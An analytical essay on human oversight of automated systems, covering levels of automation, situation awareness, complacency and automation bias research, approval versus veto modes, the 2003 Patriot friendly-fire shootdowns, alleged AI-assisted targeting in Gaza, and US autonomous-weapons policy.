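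Robot contests are a more practical test. A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, used coactive design and won DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013. It came second in the 2015 finals, where other teams used FlexBE. All the teams in the virtual contest controlled the same simulated robot, so the win was not due to better hardware. But the team may have had better programmers or more practice, and no team competed both with and without coactive design.

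### The argument against levels of automation

The same researchers object to using levels of automation to guide design. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) partly in response to a US Defense Science Board report on autonomy in military systems. According to a University of Colorado summary of the article, the myths include the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. The case against levels rests on four premises.

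Capability and authority vary separately. The plant robot is able to close the cooling valve but isn't allowed to, while a clumsier robot might be allowed to but drop the wrench. Johnson and colleagues point out that the familiar ten-level scale measures only authority, so a machine can rate high on it without being competent.

Another premise is that capability and authority both depend on the task and the situation. This is a reason not to give a machine a single autonomy rating. It is a much weaker objection to the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and no objection to giving each decision its own level of autonomy.

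The critics also reject what they call the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the work that remains. Once the robot turns valves, the operator has the new job of following what it is doing. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of a remote rover in which transparency became the biggest problem as the rover's autonomy increased. Parasuraman and his co-authors also accepted that automation changes the operator's work, but they still used levels of automation.

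The critics' remaining premise is that designers who begin by choosing a level settle who does what and neglect how the parties will support each other. Two plant robots might both wait for approval at level 5, but one sends a picture and a leak rate while the other sends only "Close valve? Yes/No". The first robot's operator has a much better chance of deciding well. The example shows that a level leaves out something essential, but not that choosing a level makes designers forget it. The critics support that claim with arguments rather than a comparison of design teams.

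An essay in Technology and Society objects that a scheme like the standard levels of driving automation "points in one direction and says nothing about the desirability of the destination". The criticism is fair to anyone who assumes that a higher level is better, but Sheridan and Verplank presented their scale as a set of options.

Defenders can reply that levels make designs comparable. The difference between level 5 and level 6 determines what happens when the operator is asleep, and levels express that difference more briefly than any interdependence table. Kaber and Endsley could not have run their experiment without fixed levels to compare. Work on software agents also uses levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes five of them but accepts the critics' separation of capability from authority, treating autonomy as a choice that developers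 make for a given set of capabilities.

The reply works for single decisions. "Level 5" clearly and usefully describes how the plant robot handles the cooling valve on Tuesday, but as a label for the whole robot it is wrong for most of what the robot does that night. A designer would do better to work out the dependencies first and then give each decision a level.

### Operators and changing stances

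Situated autonomy avoids the fault of the single number, but it makes the machine harder for its operator to follow. If a robot has eight goals and can take any of five stances towards each, there are 390,625 possible combinations, and the robot may move from one to another at any moment. No operator could learn all of these as they might learn ten levels, so they would have to rely on a display that shows which goals the robot currently treats as its own.

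Experiments with human operators could show whether people can work with such a machine, but few appear to have tested Hexmoor's notion this way. Later research has mostly extended the theory. The 2022 paper on dependence networks offers definitions and leaves autonomy itself for future work. The wider field has not adopted Hexmoor's usage either. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) calls the term "autonomy" conceptually ambiguous and notes that many papers use it only as a label for a whole class of machines, as in "autonomous vehicle".

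A useful experiment would give two groups of operators equally capable robots, except that one group's robots would have a single autonomy level and the other's would have a separate stance for each goal. The researchers could pause the task without warning and ask the operators whether they or the robot would make the next decision. They could also plant a few errors like the outdated pipe record and count how often each group stopped the robot before it turned the valve.

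## Situation awareness and automation bias: what the operator knows when asked

When the plant robot asks whether to close the cooling valve, this may be its first question of the night. The operator has the picture, the leak rate and the authority to decide, but has spent the past four hours on other robots and may not know that the day shift rerouted this pipe. Human factors researchers would say the operator lacks situation awareness. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, describes the three levels of awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley distinguished: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the plant, the operator would need to see the water, know that the pipe cools a reactor, and foresee that the reactor may overheat if the valve closes.

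Machines that consult people only about major decisions face a serious objection. People who rarely take part in the work know less about what is going on, and people who know less intervene more slowly and decide worse. If both claims are true, the machine asks its operator to decide when the operator is least prepared. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls this an "automation conundrum", in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable.

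The conundrum does not mean that more automation causes more harm overall. Suppose a machine gets 5 decisions in 100 wrong and its operator catches 80% of the errors, so that one gets through. A better machine gets only 1 in 100 wrong, but its operator has stopped following closely and catches 30%. The second arrangement lets through 0.7 errors per 100 decisions, so it is safer. But anyone who counted on the operator as a safeguard has lost most of that safeguard, and the safety now comes almost entirely from the machine. (The numbers are invented.)

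### Taking over from an expert system

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested both claims with a car navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision, helped people choose a route. Its share of the work ranged over five levels, from no help to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide by themselves.

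Low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. People who had worked under full automation still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant for the route. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People have to compare the options when they choose a route themselves, but they can see the same options without comparing them when a program chooses. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

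The experiment is good evidence that automation can slow people down when they take over, but weaker evidence that it makes their decisions worse, because the loss showed up in decision time. It also differs from a consultation because the expert system stopped working, while the plant robot is still working when it asks its question and can send a picture and an explanation. An operator who gets a good explanation may recover some of the missing awareness before deciding.

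### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

One experiment can't show how general the effect is. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the broader claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results while the machine works and makes them worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them wrote with another colleague.

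Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree goes up when the machine does more within one of four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out) or when it takes on a later stage. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which shows how closely two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means that the variable being measured rose with every step up in automation, −1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

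| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The loss of awareness is much less consistent than the out-of-the-loop argument suggests. Five of the eleven experiments found lower awareness with more automation, four found no relationship, and two found higher awareness. The average only just passes a one-sided significance test. These figures don't measure how large any loss was, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes and the analysts recorded only whether differences were significant.

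Along the four stages, the harm was concentrated at the point where automation went from helping with analysis to helping with the choice of action. There, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people remember what they have worked out themselves better than what they have read, so choosing an action keeps them informed.

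The −0.90 calls for caution, however, because only two of the six experiments that crossed this boundary appear, from their individual results, to have measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same research group in Berlin, which included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The boundary makes sense, but there is little evidence for its exact location.

### Keeping the operator in the middle

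If awareness depends on making choices, designers could leave the choices to the operator and automate the rest. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports a test of this idea that compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which a computer located and identified the target and the pilot made the final decision on releasing the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper presents this as a performance reason for leaving weapon release to pilots.

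Letting people choose an action may not keep them in control if the machine always carries it out. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people do a dynamic control task at various levels of automation, which occasionally failed. Having the machine carry out actions helped most under normal conditions, but people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well from failures.

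The meta-analysis suggests that every step up in automation adds some risk after a breakdown, so there may be no safe middle level. It recommends keeping people involved in both choosing and acting wherever a takeover matters, which is difficult if the machine asks them only about major decisions. A pilot who releases every weapon and the plant operator both have the final say, but the pilot practices the decision regularly, while the operator might decide about a cooling valve once in six months.

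### Professional crews in a nuclear control room

Most of these experiments used students with a few hours' training. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 used anyone else, and in one of those the participants were military personnel working outside their own expertise. Of the four, one found that routine performance improved with automation, one found that it worsened, and two found no relationship. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found that automation affected it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may be useful for designing simple work, but object to applying it to complex work.

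*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computer system that provided varying amounts of automation. Their awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. The effect on awareness was large. The same researchers' earlier article, on what seems to be the same experiment, gives a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning that automation accounted for 30% of the variation left after removing other known effects.

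Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The support system never failed. The failure was a stuck valve in the plant.
- The awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews' own ratings showed that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.
- Eight crews in each condition may be too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the failure.
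- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

The objection about the valve is a good reason to reject the experiment as a test of automation failure, but it also makes the experiment more relevant to consultation. When the plant robot asks about the leak, the plant has a fault but the robot still works. The nuclear crews were in much the same position. Their results suggest that automation need not make trained people worse at handling faults outside the automation, as long as it keeps supporting them.

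This still only partly answers the out-of-the-loop argument. The crews were together in the control room with a procedure to carry out, so they weren't being interrupted at other work by an unexpected question. The objection about awareness also matters, because the plant operator needs to know where this pipe leads tonight, not just which pipes are generally important.

In another study, eight expert naval teams identified more critical contacts early in a scenario, and needed fewer messages to clarify what was happening, when they had a prototype decision aid. Increasing automation can thus improve what professionals know if it takes the form of a well-designed aid, but may reduce it if the machine silently handles everything.

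According to Gawron, an analysis of 143 reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1986 to 1992 found that failing to monitor was the main awareness problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by other tasks, ahead of over-reliance on automation. In one of her examples, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed near Miami in 1972 after its crew, busy with a landing gear light, did not notice that it was losing height. Incident reports can't show how often automation freed crews to watch the flight. But they suggest that an operator supervising several machines will have trouble, because attending to one distracts from the others.

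Research on cars has also produced mixed findings, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025). Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation, and studies of mental workload had conflicting results on whether it differed between partially automated and manual driving.

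### Complacency: too little checking

Operators can have low awareness because they have too much else to do or because they trust the machine too much. **Complacency** means monitoring a machine less than its real reliability warrants. If the plant robot has reported every leak for a year, its operator may stop looking at the camera pictures and miss a leak that the robot hasn't detected behind a cabinet. The Aviation Safety Reporting System's definition similarly refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

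Infrequent checking counts as complacency only if it is unjustified. An operator who rarely checks a very reliable machine may be using their time well, even though they will miss an occasional failure. To show that this operator was complacent, an investigator has to establish how much checking was justified given the machine's record. Investigators can be tempted to skip this step after an accident, because every missed failure then looks like carelessness.

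Researchers have tried to predict complacency from personality. In an experiment that Gawron reviews, 40 students managed fuel and tracked a target by hand while they monitored an automated system for failures. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring, but they also did worse at the manual tracking. Complacency scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses of attention, so the complacency questionnaire may partly measure general absent-mindedness.

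Seeing a machine fail does not necessarily stop people from relying on it, even if they generally underuse it. Gawron also describes experiments in which people could choose whether to let automation sort characters into letters and numbers. Only 35% of students chose it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, but use did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

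Deliberately exposing operators to an aid's failures during training appears to work better. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later advice significantly more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so operators who have had it might cope with breakdowns better than those experiments imply.

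Periodic manual control also has experimental support. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while they flew a simulated aircraft. Participants were poor at detecting automation failures for the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed.

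In the plant, this would mean that the operator decides about some ordinary valves each night, even though the robot could handle them. Making these decisions would keep the operator familiar with the pipes, so that a question about the cooling valve is not the first they have had to answer in six months. This would take little effort on a quiet night, but it would use up some of the time the robot was meant to save, and a manager who counts interruptions would probably end the practice.

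### Automation bias: following the machine

**Automation bias** means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking other available evidence. An operator shows this bias by accepting a robot's report of condensation without weighing the robot's picture, which shows water running across the floor. A complacent operator has stopped monitoring, whereas an operator with automation bias is making a decision but bases it on the machine's answer. The two overlap, and in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the people who followed wrong advice were those who had checked least.

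Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), with students in a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who had the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people who worked without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, people followed it 65% of the time, even though they knew that the other instruments, which contradicted it, were always right.

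Student volunteers have less to lose than pilots, so these rates should not be applied to a cockpit. But the comparison for omissions still matters, because people without an aid easily noticed the same events. It also matters for any machine that decides when to ask a person. If operators assume that no request means there is nothing to decide, they will probably never look for a decision that the machine fails to refer to them, as happened with the meteorite that RockFinder ignored.

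Familiarity with AI may reduce automation bias, but not steadily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without improving their judgment. However, the survey compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned, and its respondents were members of the public answering a questionnaire, not trained operators with real targets.

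A machine that shows its reasons gives the operator something to check. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which a route planner proposed rerouting a drone. Compliance doubled when people could see the reasons for the change, and it no longer depended on how much they trusted the planner. But compliance is desirable only when the proposal is right. If reasons make people agree more often with good and bad proposals alike, they increase automation bias. More reassuringly, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that more information helped people use an aid accurately.

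Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing the machine's confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to its accuracy in each case, but did not by itself improve the joint decisions. Those decisions may also depend on whether the person has information that the machine lacks. An operator who sees "condensation, 55% sure" has good reason to doubt the robot, but still needs a way to find out whether the pipe is leaking.

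The plant's designers could therefore have the robot send the age of the pipe record with its picture and leak rate, before it sends its recommendation. "Pipe record last updated on Monday" would give the operator a specific reason to call the reactor crew, which "Close valve? 92% confident" would not do. If the robot is relying on the old record, the 92% is wrong for the same reason as the recommendation. Checking takes time, however, and an operator with only a few seconds may have to accept the robot's report or guess.

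## Approval and veto in cockpits, drone control and weapons

An operator who has only seconds to check a machine's proposal may not respond, so designers have to decide in advance what the machine does without a response. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, **approval** (management by consent in the literature), the machine acts only if the operator agrees. At level 6, **veto** (management by exception), it acts unless the operator objects.

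In the table below, an attentive operator recognises whether a proposal is right and answers in time. An inattentive operator does not answer.

| Proposal | Operator | Under approval | Under veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Attentive | The machine acts once the operator agrees | The machine acts |
| Right | Inattentive | Nothing happens, and the benefit is lost | The machine acts |
| Wrong | Attentive | The operator refuses | The operator objects, and the machine stops |
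| Wrong | Inattentive | Nothing happens, and there is no harm | The machine acts and does harm |

Approval and veto give the same results when the operator is attentive, apart from the time it takes to agree. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, H the harm of acting on a wrong one and B the benefit of acting on a right one. If nobody answers, approval loses an average benefit of (1 − p)B because the machine doesn't act, while veto causes an average harm of pH because it does. If 5% of proposals are wrong, veto is the better default as long as a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. The ratio of harm to benefit is probably lower than that when a drone proposes a detour round a storm, but may be far higher when it proposes to release a bomb.

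The table leaves out the operator who agrees without checking. Under approval, this operator lets every wrong proposal through, just as an inattentive operator does under veto, but the log would still show a person's consent beside each action.

### Pilots who consented to the wrong thing

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred approval to veto and to full automation, and most often gave control as the reason. They leaned more towards veto when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. These conditions can conflict, since a pilot in an emergency may have very little time for a very critical task. Of the respondents, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

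In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots who have the right to consent can use it well. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilots needed to notice before they let the automation carry out the clearance.

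*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper by the same researchers, explains the two kinds of conflict. In a **goal conflict**, the clearance is at fault. It may break a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an **implementation conflict**, the clearance is fine, but the automation may do more or less than the pilot expected, or carry out the task in an undesirable way.

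The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they did not refuse or correct what the automation proposed. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes flight computers that delete all the altitude restrictions on an approach when the pilot selects a different runway. The deletion makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller expects the pilot to keep to the restrictions. A pilot who agrees to the parallel runway has also agreed to delete them, usually without noticing.

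Olson attributes such oversights partly to the way pilots monitor automated aircraft. They no longer scan all the instruments, but check the readings that should confirm what they expect. This works well for confirming an expected turn, but pilots can easily miss an extra action because they have no reason to look at the reading that would reveal it.

Attentive pilots can therefore consent to less than the machine goes on to do. Time pressure makes this worse. According to Olson, people in a hurry use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy. He also describes a 1999 simulator study in which a system automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some lost time trying to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

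In the dissertation *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, but so did low trust in the automation, so mistrust is not a simple remedy. The dissertation and Olson's papers with Sarter appear to draw on the same research, so they count as one body of evidence.

A better request for consent would state the side effects so that the pilot could refuse them, as in "Change to the parallel runway and delete three altitude restrictions?" The display also has to make the important line stand out. In another simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

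### One operator and several drones

An operator with one aircraft has time to approve each proposal, but the work grows with every aircraft added. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared approval, veto and manual control in a simulated search for targets. Twelve people each supervised one, two or four unmanned aircraft. The software's advice was always right for one group and right 95% of the time for another. Nobody told the participants which group they were in.

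Operators performed clearly better with approval than with either alternative. The extra effort of approving, which veto is usually meant to save, seems to have been worth it here. A plausible reason is that approval makes the operator look at each proposal, including the one in twenty that is wrong. The ratings of workload, awareness and trust were less clear-cut, because the effect of the automation level depended on the other conditions.

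The study had only twelve participants and at most four aircraft, so it doesn't show where the advantage ends. If, to use invented figures, each aircraft made one proposal a minute and each approval took ten seconds, four aircraft would occupy the operator for 40 seconds of every minute. Six would take up the whole minute, and with seven, proposals would begin to queue. The operator would then have to either leave aircraft idle or approve proposals too quickly to check them.

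### Two modes of the Patriot

The Patriot, a US Army system of radars and missile launchers, can work by approval or by veto. Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in Army air defence, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

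Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, during which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after the war and trusted the automatic mode too much, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

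He also criticises the automatic mode for offering few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. A veto is most useful when the operator can reject one engagement and leave the rest of the defence running. An operator whose main options are to let the system continue or switch it off will hesitate to object.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths on the coalition side. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In one case the crew consented to firing based on poor information, and in the other an officer removed the last barrier to firing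 without realising it.

### The Tornado: a minute to decide

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

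The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove's *Lessons learned*, on an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between the false classification and the aircraft's destruction. The figures need not conflict, because the longer interval also includes the missile's flight.

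One minute was enough to press a button, but the crew had little with which to check the classification:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew probably could not see.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
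- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it reached its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

The board of inquiry also found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for its radar, so waiting seemed more dangerous than firing.

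The ministry's account describes the crew launching the missile, so a person made the decision, and this does not look like a veto that came too late. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Requiring the crew's approval would therefore have changed little unless the crew also had better information or were more willing to doubt the display.

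### The F-18: consent by accident

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes they wanted a second look before each engagement. In effect, they had improvised a form of approval on top of the veto mode, because the system now held fire if nobody acted.

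Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit an F-18 in the area.

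This resembles the implementation conflicts in the cockpit, since the automation did more in response to the order than the officer expected. Approval gives operators control only if they know they are giving it. The standby arrangement used one switch both to prepare a launcher and to consent to a launch, and its effect depended on a mode that the officer had either forgotten or never known about. A separate command to fire would have let the officer prepare a launcher without consenting to a launch.

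The crew could still object by aborting the missile in flight. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence after the launch to stop the missile. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias. The crew had done what the Army trained it to do, and he doubts the crew ever knew for certain what it had hit. His view seems fairer, because the officer would have had very little time to discover that his own order had launched a missile and that the target on the display was false.

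### More control for the operator, and its price

The Defense Science Board blamed three shortcomings. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews the Army had trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in which it was used.

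Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights during the 30 days in which the nine missile engagements took place. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had seen every flight, the total would have been about 2.5 million observations, and a system that misjudged one in a million would still have produced two or three false targets. A designer who tests a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft can easily miss that such a low error rate still produces false targets.

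The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor protects a friendly crew without relying on an operator to recognise them within a minute, so in this respect it is a better safeguard than another request for approval.

An added approval can also restrict a weapon too much. Straight after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. They could now engage only when the Air Force controller specifically authorised it. Hawley points out that there is often too little time for that when a ballistic missile is incoming, and says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

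Hawley is most sceptical about what militaries accept as human control. American air defence systems had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is set to. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight to its engagement decisions, but he found that training was still too short. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

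### When missiles outpace consent

The military case for veto is strongest against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires so many missiles at once that the defenders cannot keep up. Hawley accepts this case despite his criticisms. He thinks such attacks clearly require a high level of automation, and he warns that operators can also trust a machine too little and hold it back when it should act.

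If twelve missiles are approaching a base and all must be engaged within one minute, an operator who needs 15 seconds to check each one can approve four engagements. The other eight missiles get through if the system must wait for approval. If the system can instead fire unless the operator vetoes it, it can engage all twelve, and the operator can still veto any of the four they have checked. If most of the targets are real, veto will save many lives.

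Critics answer that switching from approval to veto still left the operator examining only four targets, while the system engaged the other eight without any human judgement. It may be right to let the system do this. But a commander would be wrong to describe all twelve engagements as "under human supervision", because nobody supervised eight of them. Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, an "unreasonable performance expectation".

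Going back to human approval does not solve the problem by itself. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the operator's role in air defence, covers the Patriot shootdowns and those of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. In 1988, the captain of an American cruiser had the authority to refuse to fire, but he mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and gave the order, killing 290 people.

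The 2003 figures also show why choosing a default is hard. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were of friendly aircraft. Under the earlier formula, with two wrong launches and nine right ones, veto is the better default unless a mistaken launch does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a successful interception prevents. This is only a rough guide, because the count leaves out mistakes that crews stopped. The real share of wrong proposals may therefore have been higher. A missile carrying a chemical warhead towards a crowded camp could justify the risk of a mistaken launch, but one heading for empty desert would not.

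A compromise that used veto for missiles and approval for aircraft would not have required approval in either the Tornado or the F-18 case, because the software applies the rule according to how it classifies the target. It had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and in the F-18's case it was firing at a ballistic missile that did not exist.

A rule based on the number of targets would be harder to fool. The system could require approval for a single track and switch to veto only when many arrive together. With only nine missiles in 30 days, it would rarely have switched, so it would have needed an explicit command to fire on a lone false track like the one that led to the F-18's destruction. The rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the people who shot it down did give their consent. Interference that produced many false tracks at once could also trigger the switch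 to veto.

Under any such rule, the main human decisions come before the attack. People choose where to place the battery, which objects it may engage, when veto applies and who can switch it off. They make these choices without knowing the particular target, but they have time to think, which the operator at the console may not have.

### AI-assisted targeting and the twenty-second check

Armies that choose targets for air strikes are usually under less time pressure than a Patriot crew, because a suspected fighter at home is a less immediate threat than an incoming missile. The pace depends largely on how many strikes commanders want and how many people they assign to review them. Software that proposes targets faster can leave too little time for human review where there was enough before.

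The Israeli military has acknowledged using such software in Gaza. In 2023 it publicly described Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system that automatically extracts intelligence and recommends targets to an analyst. How carefully people reviewed the recommendations is disputed.

The most serious allegations come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described to him a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, despite knowing that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

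The military denied this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The unnamed officers and the military could both be sincere, because the military was describing its general policy, and people under pressure do not always follow policy. Timed records of the reviews would be much better evidence than the officers' accounts or the military's statement.

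If the allegation is accurate, a strike formally needed a person's consent, but checking whether the target was male could catch only one kind of error. It would catch a woman listed by mistake but miss a man with a similar name or a civilian who had acquired a militant's old phone. More time for the same check would not help. The officer would need to see the evidence behind the identification and be able to challenge it, which is also the best protection against automation bias.

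An Associated Press investigation from February 2025 describes a review that did work. An Israeli intelligence officer, also unnamed, said that a spreadsheet with an Arabic title meaning "finals" had served as evidence against several people. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students. The officer caught the mistake and said that those people might otherwise have been wrongly flagged as militants. In the same report, the military said that its analysts examined AI-assisted targets independently, together with senior officers. The case rests on one person's word, but it shows that useful approval requires someone who opens the file, understands it and can stop the process.

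### What American policy requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the American rules for autonomy in weapons. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This is not a requirement for approval. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions. It does not specify how long an operator must have, how much they must know about a target or how to interpret an operator's silence. According to a primer by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, human judgement here means wider human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon,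 rather than manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who activates an air defence system in a suitable place against suitable threats may have exercised the required judgement before any target appears.

The directive does require developers to test weapons realistically, make the controls understandable to trained operators and design the weapons to work as commanders intend. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

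One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or numerous attacks and target only objects, not people. This exemption makes the military argument for veto part of policy. But restricting targets to objects gives limited protection to people inside an object that the weapon has misidentified, such as the crew of the Tornado.

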